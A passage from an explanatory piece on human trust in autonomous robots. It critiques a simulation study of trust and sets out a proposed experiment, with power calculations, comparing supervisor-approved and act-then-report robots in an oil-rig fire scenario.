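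| Scenario | Robots' reliability | Robots' autonomy | Trust at the start | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robots | 40% | 90% | 70 | 73 |
| Baseline | 70% | 70% | 50 | 59 |
| High workload | 70% | 30% | 50 | 61 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 70% | 20 | 38 |

Trust was highest in the scenario with the most autonomous robots, even though they were the least reliable. This is mostly because the simulated people in that scenario started with the most trust, which rose by only three points. Kalluri instead reads the scenario as a warning that people can keep trusting a robot that repeatedly fails. Autonomy also never changed by itself between scenarios, and it isn't among the eight factors that Kalluri checked against earlier research.

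That check was partly circular because Kalluri used a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues both to set some of the model's rates and to judge its results. Even so, the model matched only four of the eight benchmarks.

Simulations can reveal unexpected consequences of their assumptions. Kalluri made each failure count for more than each success, yet total gains in trust exceeded total losses in every scenario because gains had more opportunities to accumulate. Researchers can also use simulations to test their planned analysis before running an experiment. For example, they can simulate supervisors whose trust rises by five points after a handover, then check that the analysis finds that increase.

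### A protocol for the rig

An experiment on the oil-rig emergency could assign separate groups to two versions of the robot. It would compare level 5, where the supervisor approves each move, with level 7, where the robot acts and then reports.

1. The researchers recruit 256 people and preregister the plan. Each person arrives, learns what the robots do, and rates their trust in automation and their confidence in managing the fire themselves. Only then does software assign them at random to one of four groups of 64, so people who fail to turn up can't unbalance the groups.
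2. At both levels, the assistant names the robot it has picked and gives the same reason, such as a heat reading from the east tower. At level 5 it asks for approval, while at level 7 it reports that the robot has left. The software times each robot's arrival so that it is the same at both levels, provided the supervisor answers within ten seconds.
3. For half the people at each level, the robots make no errors. For the other half, the wheeled robot gets stuck twice, for 20 seconds each time, on debris that nobody could have seen. The fire goes out in every group.
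4. After one mission, everyone fills in Schaefer's 14-item scale. The main score leaves out the two items about following instructions, which mean different things at the two levels. People also estimate how often the robot would succeed unaided, how likely the next fire is to go out under the same arrangement, and how much of the result was due to them.
5. Finally, everyone chooses a level for a second fire, with a cash bonus if the robots put it out. This measures reliance separately from trust.

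Measuring trust and reliance separately matters because a combined score can be hard to interpret. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), 27 people rated three forms of automation for managing medicines. The score for "trust and reliance" differed significantly between them (p = 0.021), but it combined questions about trust with one about double-checking the system. Somebody can trust a system more and still double-check it, so the score alone doesn't show whether trust or double-checking changed.

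The main analysis would compare all 128 people at level 5 with all 128 at level 7. If the standard deviation is again about 13.4, the experiment would have an 85 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference, and an 82 per cent chance of showing equivalence within five points if there is no difference. Within each version of the robot, it would have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect. It could reliably detect that the handover's effect differed between the two versions only if the gap was at least about nine points.

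Some supervisors will refuse a proposal at level 5 or call a robot back at level 7, and their missions will then differ from the others. Sensible proposals should make this rare, but the analysis should still include these supervisors. How responsible supervisors feel will also vary between levels, which the last question in step 4 measures.

At 45 minutes a session, the experiment would take 192 hours, which a university laboratory could manage with students. Repeating it with working control-room staff would be harder. With 20 operators at each level and only the error-free robot, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, so several companies would probably have to pool their staff.
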